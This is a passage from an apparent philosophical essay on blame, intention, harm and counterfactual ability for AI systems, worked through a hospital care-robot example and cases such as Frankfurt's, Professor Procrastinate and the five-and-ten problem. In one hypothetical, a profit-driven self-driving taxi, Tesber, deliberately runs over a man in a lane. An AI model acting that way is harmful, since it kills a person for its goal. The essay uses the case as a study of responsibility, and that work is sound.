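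This saves the principle but concedes much to Frankfurt. Capes allows that Jones may deserve as much blame as if there had been no neuroscientist, so Capes and Frankfurt can agree on how much to blame Jones. A program that applied Capes's version would also have to represent whether the decision came from Jones's own reasoning or from outside force, which is the information Frankfurt thought mattered. *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015) reports that Widerker himself later concluded that the principle is probably false. He had come to accept that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without helping to cause it.

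### How Black knows what Jones will decide

Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to do. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Critics, including Widerker and Robert Kane, raised a dilemma about this sign. If the sign guarantees the decision, earlier causes have already fixed what Jones will do. People who think determinism rules out responsibility will then deny that he is responsible, so the example assumes what it was meant to help prove. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently after Black saw it, so he had an alternative.

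The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers, including Fischer's. Fischer supposes, for the sake of argument, that the sign guarantees Jones's decision and that Jones is therefore not responsible. Even then, he argues, Black would not be the reason Jones is excused, because Black never interfered. The mere lack of alternatives would therefore not be what excuses Jones.

Derk Pereboom changes the sign that triggers the device. His character Joe is considering tax evasion and could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him first. If one did, a device in his brain would make him choose evasion. No such reason occurs to him, though one might have at any moment, and he decides to evade the tax. Nothing guaranteed in advance that Joe would decide this on his own, but he could not have decided otherwise.

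Alfred Mele and David Robb remove the sign. In their version, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set time unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that time. Critics reply that ruling out every alternative may amount to determining the decision.

According to the Encyclopedia, there is little consensus. Even some philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism reject Frankfurt's argument for that view. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, for example, argues that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who already believes the principle.

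The dilemma is mostly a problem for people who already think determinism rules out responsibility. Anyone who accepts that an agent can be responsible for a decision determined by earlier causes can suppose that the twitch guarantees what Jones decides, and the example still works.

### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control, but denies that this alone makes responsibility compatible with determinism. One reason is that Black, in Frankfurt's example, never intervenes, whereas under determinism the causes that fix an act also produce it.

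Fischer and Mark Ravizza later developed a positive account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They distinguish regulative control, which requires alternatives, from guidance control, which does not. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, but the instructor would have made the car go right if she had tried to steer it elsewhere. Sally has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she could not have made it go another way.

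Fischer and Ravizza say an agent has guidance control if the mechanism that actually produced its choice responds to reasons. Testing this requires a counterfactual. We keep the mechanism the same, change the reasons and ask whether the mechanism would have produced a different choice. We also have to leave Black out, because he would override the result.

We can test this in the care-robot model by keeping the equation for the robot's choice and changing the information it receives. Setting C = 1 would not test it, because that overrides the robot's own way of choosing. With the earlier badness figures of 100 for the injury and 8 for waking the ward, the robot stayed silent at a 0.1 risk of a fall. If its sensors had indicated a risk of 0.2, the expected badness would have been 20 for silence and 14 for a call, so the robot would have called. It therefore responds to at least one relevant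 reason, unlike a robot that would stay silent whatever its sensors detected.

It is less clear how responsive a mechanism has to be. A hired killer who would have spared his victim for a higher fee responds to money but perhaps not to any moral reason. One also has to decide where the mechanism begins and ends. Suppose a robot's planner weighs the risk to the patient, but a separate filter blocks all calls at night. The planner responds to reasons, but the program as a whole does not. If the planner chose not to call and the filter never had to act, the filter played the same part as Black, and under Fischer and Ravizza's approach we would test only the planner. If the filter blocked a call that the planner had chosen to make, it helped produce the silence and has to be included in the test.

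### What the act expresses

Quality-of-will accounts judge agents by what they care about, as expressed in their conduct. If a woman steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, that is no reason to think badly of her. If she does it to hurt you, it is fitting to call her cruel.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that AI systems can be blameworthy on such an account, and that some systems of this kind already exist or probably will soon. They mean only that it can be fitting to judge a system negatively and disapprove of what it did. They do not claim that it deserves punishment.

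They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. Late one night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would cost time and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit, does the same thing in the same circumstances. Travis is blameworthy because his act expresses indifference to morality. Altehenger and colleagues give a three-step argument that Tesber is too:

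- Tesber can have desires. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one represents as a way of getting it. On another, it is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Tesber could meet either condition. (If desires are dispositions to have feelings, they leave the question open.)
- Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people, since profit is its only goal on the road.
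- The lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.

The third step relies on the counterfactual that Tesber would have stopped if it had had a strong enough desire to avoid killing. Altehenger and colleagues recognise that such a counterfactual is not enough for an explanation. A failed harvest would have succeeded if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but the absence of such aliens does not explain the failure. A lack of rain can explain it, because rain falls in nearby possible worlds. They argue that Tesber also has the missing desire in nearby worlds, since its designers could easily have programmed it in. Dogs and toddlers do not have such a sophisticated desire in any nearby world, so they are not to blame on this account.

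On an account of this kind, Tesber's blame therefore depends on whether it would have stopped with better goals, not on whether it could have stopped given the goals it had.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots resemble manipulated people and are not responsible for what they do, because engineers gave them goals they cannot get rid of. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a man is still ruthless even if a bad childhood or an evil neuroscientist made him so, though his history may make it unfair to punish him.

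This is a good reply in the case of Travis, but it assumes that a taxi can be ruthless. Tesber could instead be a dangerous product with a badly chosen objective, which would explain the same conduct. Altehenger and colleagues suggest that blaming Tesber itself can still be useful, since blame can express protest, affirm a norm and start a conversation about what happened. But people could also do all of this by criticising the company.

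The appeal to nearby worlds creates another difficulty. Suppose two taxis have identical software, but one company almost gave its taxi a desire to avoid killing people, while the other would never have considered it. If both taxis run somebody over, only the first is blameworthy, because only the first has the missing desire in nearby worlds. Yet the taxis differ only in their companies' histories, which played no part in how either taxi chose, much like Black's presence in Frankfurt's story. Altehenger and colleagues could drop the condition, but they would then need another way to avoid blaming dogs and toddlers. They say that blaming dogs and toddlers in this limited sense would be less of a problem than it seems.

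### The care-robot case

If the injury is more than about fourteen times as bad as waking the ward, a robot that cared enough about the patient would have called a nurse. On a quality-of-will account that allows robots to have desires, the robot is then blameworthy because its silence expresses too little concern, even if every nurse was busy. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the robot can be responsible for staying silent if its program would have called a nurse in response to a greater risk.

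## Which alternative acts belong in the comparison

So far the robot has had two options, calling a nurse and staying silent. Suppose it could also have rolled up to the bed and blocked the patient's way, which would certainly have prevented a fall. The robot still stays silent and the patient still falls, but the extra option changes how the silence is judged. The risk after silence is still 0.1, but the lowest risk the robot could have achieved drops from 0.03 to 0, so delta rises from 0.07 to 0.1. On the strict strategic reading, the robot goes from not responsible to responsible, because it now had an act that would have protected the patient whatever the nurses were doing. On the causal account, its silence now counts as causing the injury even if every nurse was busy.

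Every account that compares acts needs a list of options, but the account's definitions do not supply one. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the options are the values of an action variable, and the modeler chooses those values. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test for whether something is a means needs no list because it keeps the act fixed.

### Adding an option

An agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all its alternatives, so for a fixed N, adding alternatives can raise it but never lower it. An accuser therefore has a motive to add alternatives, and a manufacturer to remove them. The cost of an added alternative limits how much it can raise the degree. With N = 10 and a cost of 2 for waking the ward, the robot's degree was 0.056. Adding the alternative of blocking the patient's way raises it only if blocking costs less than 4.4.

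An option with a very high cost can still raise blame indirectly, because N has to exceed the cost of every act on the list. If blocking would distress the patient so much that it costs 15, N must rise to, say, 16. This changes the discount for calling from 8/10 to 14/16 and raises the robot's degree of blame from 0.056 to 0.061. This seems to be a defect of the formula, since nobody would blame the robot for refusing to block, yet adding that option increases its blame for not calling.

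Parker and colleagues hold an agent responsible for a set of failures only if a single plan would have avoided all of them. In their example, the cleaning robot Anna neither waters the plants nor empties the bins. She had one plan that would have watered the plants and another that would have emptied the bins, but none that would have done both. If being able to avoid either failure were enough to make her responsible for the pair, she would be just as responsible as if she had also had a plan that did both jobs.

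Physical ability is a poor criterion for what belongs on the list, since a robot with wheels can physically do a great many things that its software would never consider. If no engineer wrote a blocking routine, the manufacturer can reasonably leave blocking off the robot's list. But the manufacturer could have had the routine written, so it belongs on the manufacturer's own list. (Whether a deterministic program has any options at all is a separate question.)

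### Reference sets

The reference set used to test intention can be smaller than the option set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use two examples to show that choosing the reference set badly leads to wrong conclusions about what the agent intended.

Daniel, a philanthropist, gets 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each programme has an overhead of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Daniel chooses programme 1, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The table gives the value of his alternatives if some of programme 1's results would have happened anyway.

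| Results settled in advance | Value of programme 2 | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both programme 2 and doing nothing, Daniel would switch to programme 2 if only the result for the schools were settled, because 9 is more than 8. Under the definition, he then intends to support the schools but not the clinics, which seems wrong. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he would give up programme 1 only if both results were settled, so he intends both.

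Comparing an act only with doing nothing is not always enough, however. In the other example, an agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He assigns 10 to each life saved, −1 to any rescue, and −10.5 to ruining his new shoes, which would happen if he saved Tom and Jim. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5, and saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the definition implies that he intends to save George, but not that he intends to protect his shoes. If the set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the definition does imply that he intends to protect his shoes, because if they were going to stay clean anyway, that rescue would be worth 19 and he would choose it.

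Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe saving Tom and Jim as the act that society views as moral. Each reference set can be read as part of a question, which makes it less odd that a man's intentions should depend on what society thinks. If asked why he saved George instead of nobody, he could truthfully mention George's life, but if asked why he saved one person instead of two, he would have to mention his shoes. An investigator who reports an agent's intention should therefore also report the comparison.

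For the care robot, staying silent already counts as doing nothing, so the reference set must contain some other act. If silence is compared with calling, the robot's intention was to keep the ward asleep. But if the robot could have blocked the patient's way quietly, that intention doesn't explain why it didn't, and the investigator has to look for another, such as leaving the patient free to move.

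### Praise and default acts

Comparing an act with every alternative gives absurd results for praise. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so compared with shooting him, Bob raised Tom's chance of living from 0 to 1 and would earn full praise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an act with a default act, which is usually doing nothing. Bob did nothing, so the difference is 0 and he earns no praise.

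They also want praise to increase with what the agent risks or gives up, so somebody who risks his life gets more praise. An agent gets no credit for results it did not intend, or for effort that an easier and equally effective act would have made unnecessary.

The formula they print for this can give a degree of praise above 1, though they want it to stay at or below 1. It adds to delta the remainder, 1 − delta, multiplied by (M − C(a<sub>0</sub>) + C(a))/M, where a<sub>0</sub> is the default act and M is a large number like N. This fraction is more than 1 whenever the act costs more than the default. If a rescue raises somebody's chance of survival by 0.5, costs 50 more than doing nothing and M is 100, the degree of praise is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. Using (C(a) − C(a<sub>0</sub>))/M instead would give 0.75 and keep the degree below 1.

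The default can be an action. For a lifeguard on duty, it could be to attempt a rescue, and an ordinary rescue would then earn no praise. A robot that calls a nurse earns some praise if the default is to stay silent, but none if the default is to call.

### Threats and omissions

Suppose a robber holds a gun to a bank clerk's head and the clerk opens the safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended act to have an alternative, so whether the clerk intended to open the safe depends on which options the model includes. He did not intend it if opening the safe is his only option in the model, but he did if the model also includes refusing and being shot.

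Blame varies much less between the two models. With one option, there is no alternative to compare, so the clerk is not to blame for the theft. With two, he could have prevented the theft by refusing, but he would have been killed, so his degree of blame is about 0.01, like Bob's for not dying to save Tom. The two-option model seems better because it represents the threat as a reason for what he did instead of treating him as if he had no choice. It also represents the choice for which we might blame a clerk who shoots a customer on the robber's orders, although the formula gives this clerk 0.01 as well unless somebody chooses a larger N.

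Omissions are difficult because too many people had a relevant option. The patient would not have fallen if a visitor, a cleaner or an off-duty surgeon had sat beside the bed, so each of their absences caused the injury by the but-for test. The blame formula excludes anyone who had no reason to think that a patient was in danger. But suppose the surgeon knew about this patient and would have lost a night's sleep by staying, a cost of 5 when N is 10. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, almost the same as the robot's 0.056, although watching the ward was the robot's job.

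The model needs information about duties to separate the surgeon from the robot. *AUDITA*, for example, represents an unsent message if an agent had a duty to send it. Applying the same rule to the surgeon would remove staying from her list of alternatives. That would be a mistake if she had seen the patient begin to fall and could have caught him with one hand, because even a stranger should do that. Keeping the option on the list and giving more weight to the burden of acting when an agent has no special duty would handle both cases.

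### The agent's own later choices

Some options take time, so their results depend on what the agent does later. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith and became well known through *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019), the professor is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst result.

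Actualists judge an option by what the agent would do after choosing it, so they think he should decline. Possibilists judge it by the best the agent could do after choosing it, so they think he should accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, both sides can agree that he is able to write the review, but they disagree about whether this ability makes writing it a relevant option when he answers the invitation.

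The strongest argument for actualism is that following possibilism can lead to disaster. Even if the professor was certain not to write the review after accepting, and somebody would die as a result, possibilism would still imply that he ought to accept. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if he will not write. This makes the view consistent, but he has to answer the invitation today, and only the conditional obligation helps him do that well.

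Possibilists can object that actualism excuses people because of their own faults. A conscientious colleague with the same abilities would have to accept, while the professor is allowed to decline because he is lazy. Actualism also seems to give him obligations he cannot fulfil together. He ought to decline, but also ought to accept and write, since doing both would be better than declining.

Jackson and Pargetter answer, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that the professor can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote, it would be true that he would write after accepting, so he would have no obligation to decline and would breach no obligation. This does not remove the conflict for the professor as he is, and Smith worded her own version of actualism to avoid that conflict. Jackson and Pargetter also separate the question of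 how to evaluate options from that of how to select them. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they hold that the right set of options depends on which question one wants to answer.

In a causal model, an actualist intervenes only on the present act and lets the agent's program determine the later one, while a possibilist intervenes on both. Suppose blocking the patient's way requires the robot to stay at the bedside for ten minutes, but there is a 0.8 probability that it would leave to answer another alarm. If it left, the patient would by then be half out of bed and would fall with probability 0.2.

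| How we treat the robot's later conduct | Risk of a fall if it starts to block | Delta for silence |
|---|---|---|
| As the program would determine it | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.07, from comparison with calling |
| As the best it could do | 0 | 0.1, from comparison with blocking |

The strategic accounts agree with possibilism here, since they count a strategy the agent could have followed even if the agent would have abandoned it halfway.

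An actualist robot needs an accurate forecast of its own behaviour, including how it will respond to future alarms. If the forecast is too pessimistic, the robot may never try to block a patient's way and so never collect the evidence that would correct the forecast. A possibilist robot needs only a list of what it could do at each step, but it will start tasks it will later abandon.

Smith proposed a narrower sense of ability, on which an agent can now perform a later act only if it would perform that act if it now wanted to. A robot that can switch off other alarms for ten minutes has this ability, so staying at the bedside is a present option. A robot that will leave no matter what it now decides lacks it. This seems the right test for choosing an act, since an agent cannot use advice that it will later ignore. Lacking the ability need not excuse the robot afterwards, because an investigator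 can judge leaving the bedside as a separate act with its own alternatives. The manufacturer could also have built a more reliable robot.

### Baselines for harm

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is that an act harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. But the agent would have done something else instead, and the size of the harm depends on what that is. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes the comparison explicit by choosing a default action. The harm is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, ignoring the cases where she would have been worse off, which count towards the benefit instead.

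They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. Half of patients would have recovered untreated, and treatment 2 kills 20% of them, so its expected harm relative to no treatment is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 1's expected harm is 0.

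The two wards differ in the same way. In the first, a call has a benefit of 0.07 relative to silence and causes no falls. In the second, a call has a benefit of 0.1 but also a harm of 0.03, because the alarm itself makes some patients fall. The net benefit is 0.07 in both wards, but a robot that gave extra weight to harm would be more reluctant to call in the second.

Changing the default changes the harm of the original robot's silence. The table counts only the injury and gives it a badness of 1.

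| Default act | Expected harm of silence before the act | Expected harm once the patient has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Call a nurse | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Block the patient's way | 0.1 | 1 |

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An act harms a person if it leaves them below this level and causes their outcome instead of a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative act would not have left them worse off. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action cannot account for accidents. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, as the guidelines require, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If prescribing that drug is the default action, the harm is zero, although the drug clearly hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only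 a point of comparison, not a statement of what the doctor should have done, so one can choose no treatment as the default to find out whether the drug did harm.

Even with a default utility, we still need a list of options. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. His utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car, and 1 if he is unhurt. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to react, so it gives the software only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob, because if we hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence. The harm was not strict, since doing nothing would in fact have injured him more severely. Bob says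 that he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. Adding this third option makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues do not decide who is right, but they identify the disagreement as one about which options to include.

Richens and colleagues raise a stronger objection with a case about golf clubs. Alice has no duty to give Bob her clubs and keeps them. Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Alice then harmed Bob too, because keeping the clubs also left him below that level and giving them to him would have prevented the robbery. With default actions, we can compare Eve's robbery with leaving Bob alone and Alice's choice with keeping her clubs, so only Eve harmed him.

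The case supports using default actions when several people affect one victim, since each person can have a different default. Each choice of default still needs a justification, and neither paper offers a general method for providing one.

### What could justify a baseline

A duty or a promise can set the default act against which an agent's conduct is compared. Richens and colleagues contrast a doctor who fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require with a bystander who has no duty of care. In both cases the patient goes untreated and dies. The doctor's default is to treat, so the omission has a positive expected harm. The bystander's default is not to treat, so the same omission fails to benefit the patient but does not harm them. This fits ordinary judgement, but the duty is itself a moral premise. A robot cannot work out its duties from a definition of harm that presupposes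 them, although it could take them from a hospital's rules.

Another possible baseline is the act that burdens the agent least, which is often to do nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that this is typically the default. It keeps strangers from being answerable for every rescue they did not attempt, but it is a poor baseline for the care robot, because the hospital installed it to do something when a patient gets up.

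An act can also be compared with what normally happens. Beckers and colleagues discuss a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, they find it plausible that the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he does not. Normal behaviour is easier to observe than duty, but using it as the baseline can excuse bad practice. If every hospital's robots stayed silent at night, silence would be normal, and a robot's silence would not count as harming a patient.

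Urbaniak and colleagues let the analyst assign probabilities to the alternatives and average over them instead of choosing one, though the analyst still has to defend the probabilities. If we gave calling a probability of 0.9 and blocking a probability of 0.1, the average reduction in risk would be 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073. The unusual option, blocking, then changes the result only slightly, whereas taking the highest value raises it to 0.1.

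Choosing the alternatives by a stated convention requires less moral argument. Medical trials usually compare a drug with a placebo, and readers can interpret the result because they know what the drug was compared with. A hospital could specify in its protocol which acts its robots must consider when a patient gets up. It would have to do so before anybody fell, because afterwards the patient's lawyer and the manufacturer would dispute whether blocking the patient belonged on the list. The convention would not show that the hospital had chosen the right acts. If the protocol omitted an easy way to prevent falls, the patient could object to it, and the hospital would have to defend it against other protocols it could have written.

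## In what sense a program could have acted otherwise

A deterministic program does the same thing whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same input. If the care robot runs such a program, it would stay silent every time we reran the night of the fall. Yet every account that compares acts has treated a call as one of the robot's options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices, but that assumption doesn't explain what makes "it could have called" true.

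### McCarthy's definition of "can"

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a definition of "can" that applies to deterministic machines, and McCarthy (2000) revised it in *Free Will – Even for Robots*. They picture the world as a system of connected machines that send one another signals. To find out what one machine can do, you cut the wires that carry its output and feed in signals of your own. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it, regardless of which signals its own program would have sent.

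McCarthy's example has three machines. The second is a counter that starts at 0 and never goes down. At the first step, the first machine sends it a 2 and the third sends it a 0, so the counter moves to 2 and never reads 1. The first machine won't make the counter read 1, but it can, because sending a 1 at the first step would have done so. The third machine can't, because the first machine's 2 takes the counter past 1 whatever the third sends.

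We can apply this to the ward by cutting the wire from the robot to the nurses and sending them a call over it ourselves. The calculation is the same as setting C = 1, so the robot could have prevented the fall if a nurse was free. The result depends on the robot's place in the ward, not on its program.

McCarthy argues that a program which decides by reasoning has not yet worked out what it will do, so while it reasons it should treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. This is a good reason to use the definition when choosing an act. It leaves open whether the definition also suits blame, which McCarthy says he is not discussing.

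He gives two versions for a machine that also receives signals from outside. In the first, a single sequence of outputs has to achieve the goal whatever those signals are. In the second, the outputs may depend on the signals, so the machine can achieve a goal if some machine in its place would always achieve it. The second version is close to Naumov and Tao's knowledge condition. The driver who didn't know the truck's speed couldn't be sure of avoiding a collision in either sense. A self-driving car that received the speed by radio could avoid one in the second sense, even if its own software ignored the radio.

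The answer also depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. If we draw it at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, because some motion of his joints would carry him over it. If we draw it where the nerves meet the muscles, he can't, because his muscles' limits now count. He can still ride a unicycle, since suitable nerve signals would keep him upright. To explain why he can't dial a secret telephone number that he doesn't know, we have to draw the boundary further in, between whatever makes his decisions and the part of the brain that holds his knowledge. McCarthy thinks that several of these senses of "can" are useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. He regards the narrowest sense, in which people can do only what they actually do, as superfluous.

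The same question arises for the robot in the earlier example, in which a planner weighed the risk to the patient and a separate filter blocked all calls at night. The robot would have called if the filter's output had been different, but not if only the planner's output had been, because the filter would have blocked it. An investigator who claims that "the robot" could have called should therefore specify which part of it.

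Even a very simple machine can satisfy this definition. A kitchen timer with a wire to the nurses' station can summon a nurse when a patient gets up, but nobody would blame the timer for failing to. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) describes a more demanding kind of choice. The program works out what would follow from each of several acts, using a theory that leaves open which one it will perform. It then deterministically performs the act whose results it prefers. A chess program that compares moves chooses in this sense, but a tic-tac-toe program that looks up each position in a table does not, even if it makes the same moves as a program that compares them.

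Two care robots could therefore behave identically although only one made a choice, and this difference seems relevant to blame. If a robot compared silence with a call, we can criticise its estimate of the risk or the weight it gave to the injury. If it used a table, any comparison took place when somebody filled in the table, so we should criticise how that was done. McCarthy does not go this far. He thinks praise and blame require more structure than his simple kind of free will, and he is unsure whether all praise or blame of robots is artificial.

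Philosophers who think that determinism rules out responsibility will object that none of this gives the robot a real alternative, because its program and past still fixed the result of the comparison. Adding chance could meet this objection. Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, counts an agent as having free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make a different one at random. A robot with this mechanism could have made the call in exactly the same circumstances. But the random call would not depend on the robot's estimate of the risk, so the robot can hardly be blamed for not making it.

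### Varying the act, the strategy or the training

Even if we agree that the robot could have called, we can imagine several ways the call might have happened, and each supports a different complaint.

The simplest counterfactual changes only the act and leaves the program as it was. If the robot had called that night, the patient's risk would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.03, which supports a complaint against its silence.

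We can also keep the program and change its input. Suppose the patient's true risk of injury was 0.2, but a dirty sensor reported 0.1. With the earlier badness figures of 100 for the injury and 8 for waking the ward, the robot would have called if it had received the correct reading. The complaint is then about the sensor, or whoever should have cleaned it. If the robot would have stayed silent whatever the reading, the complaint is about its disposition.

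To assess a disposition fully, we change the robot's strategy, which may affect more than one act. Suppose two wards share one nurse, who is free with probability 0.7, and a robot in each ward runs the same program. In each ward, a patient with a 0.1 risk of falling gets up at the same moment. If we change only one robot's act, so that it calls the nurse, its patient's risk drops by 0.07. If we change the program, both robots call, but the nurse can reach only one patient, so each patient's risk drops by 0.035 on average. The new strategy wakes two wards and on average prevents no more falls than a single call would. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their framework applies to strategies as well as to single acts, so one could calculate a degree of blame for either, but the two may differ.

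Changing the training or the design means changing something the developer did. Suppose the developer skipped a test that had a 0.6 probability of revealing that the robot stayed silent too often, and would have fixed the fault after finding it. Skipping the test then raised the risk to a patient like this one by 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042. This is less than the robot's own delta of 0.07, but the decision affected every robot the developer sold. Over 10,000 such nights, skipping the test adds 420 expected falls.

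A complaint against the developer must name a specific alternative. "The robot would have called if its makers had trained it properly" is true of almost any robot if "properly" means "so that it calls". A real change in training would also have had other effects. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) compares text from language models with the text that the same models would have produced after modifications such as steering their internal representations, editing facts they had learned and training them to follow instructions. These modifications often had unintended effects; interventions that targeted gender, for example, also changed unrelated passages. A developer accused of not making a robot more cautious about falls can fairly ask what else the change would have done.

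### Changing the past to fit the act

In a deterministic model, an event could have been different only if the laws or the background conditions had been different. An intervention on the act changes a law by replacing the equation that produced the act, and it leaves the past unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises another option, which keeps all the laws and changes the background conditions, preferably only slightly, so that they lead to the supposed event.

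The example has three variables. X equals its own background factor, Y equals X plus a second factor, and Z equals X + Y plus a third. We observe that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors must be 1, 1 and −1. The table shows what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3.

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on Y | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, changing only Y's own background factor | 1 | 3 |
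| Backtracking, changing only X's background factor | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking, changing both factors equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

One can divide the change between the two factors in infinitely many other ways, so von Kügelgen and colleagues need a measure of how close one set of background conditions is to another. With the measure in their example, Z is most likely to be 3.5 if both factors are equally easy to change. The most likely value moves towards 3 if X's factor is harder to change and towards 4 if Y's is. Backtracking therefore has a version of the problem Lewis had with similarity between worlds.

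In the care-robot equations, D affects only the robot's choice, so backtracking gives the same results as an intervention. A more realistic robot would respond to its sensors. Suppose it calls only when a sensor flags a patient as frail, and frail patients who get up fall with probability 0.5 unless a nurse comes. The sensor did not flag this patient, whose risk was 0.1. If we backtrack, we infer from the supposed call that the sensor flagged the patient and that he was frail, so the risk after the call is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Calling then looks more dangerous than staying silent. An intervention leaves the patient as he was, so the risk after the call is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

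Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.15 describes the kind of night on which this robot would call. If we used it to excuse the robot for not calling, we would be assuming that a call makes patients frail.

Backtracking also cannot show whether an act has any effect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that it gives the same answers for any two models in which the same background conditions always lead to the same results, even if the causal connections differ. Suppose the nurse in one ward comes because the robot calls, while the nurse in another ignores the robot and comes because her own screen displays the same flag. The statement "if the robot had called, the nurse would have come" is true in both wards under backtracking. Intervening on the call shows that it has no effect in the second ward.

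For these reasons, a judgement about the act should rest on an intervention. Backtracking is more useful for diagnosis. An engineer who wants to know what would have led the robot to call can keep the program fixed and search for inputs that would produce a call. If the program's rule is simply C = 0, no background conditions lead to a call, so backtracking has no solution. The engineer then learns that this robot would have stayed silent whatever it had detected.

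People seem to reason in both ways. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, participants backtracked more often when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. So two witnesses may agree about the robot even if one says "it would have had to be a different robot to call" and the other says "a call would have saved him".

### The five-and-ten problem

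So far, someone outside the robot has asked what would have happened. An agent that knows its own program can reach absurd conclusions when it asks the same question. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show this in *Embedded Agency* with an agent that cares only about money and can take either $5 or $10. The agent has the source code for itself and its environment, which gives it whichever amount it chooses.

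The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10.

Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument has five steps:

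- Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the $5.
- The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
- The second half is also true in elementary logic, because its first clause is false: the agent does not take the $10.
- So if there is a proof of P, P is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own code.
- Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", one can prove P. There is therefore a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

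More thinking does not correct the mistake, because a long search is what turns up the proof.

Using probabilities instead of proofs leads to a related problem. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding some uncertainty makes the probability well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would then be insane, so it goes left. The agent backtracks from an action to its likely cause and bases its decision on that cause. A care robot could similarly decide not to call because it would call only if it were malfunctioning, and a malfunctioning robot is a danger to patients.

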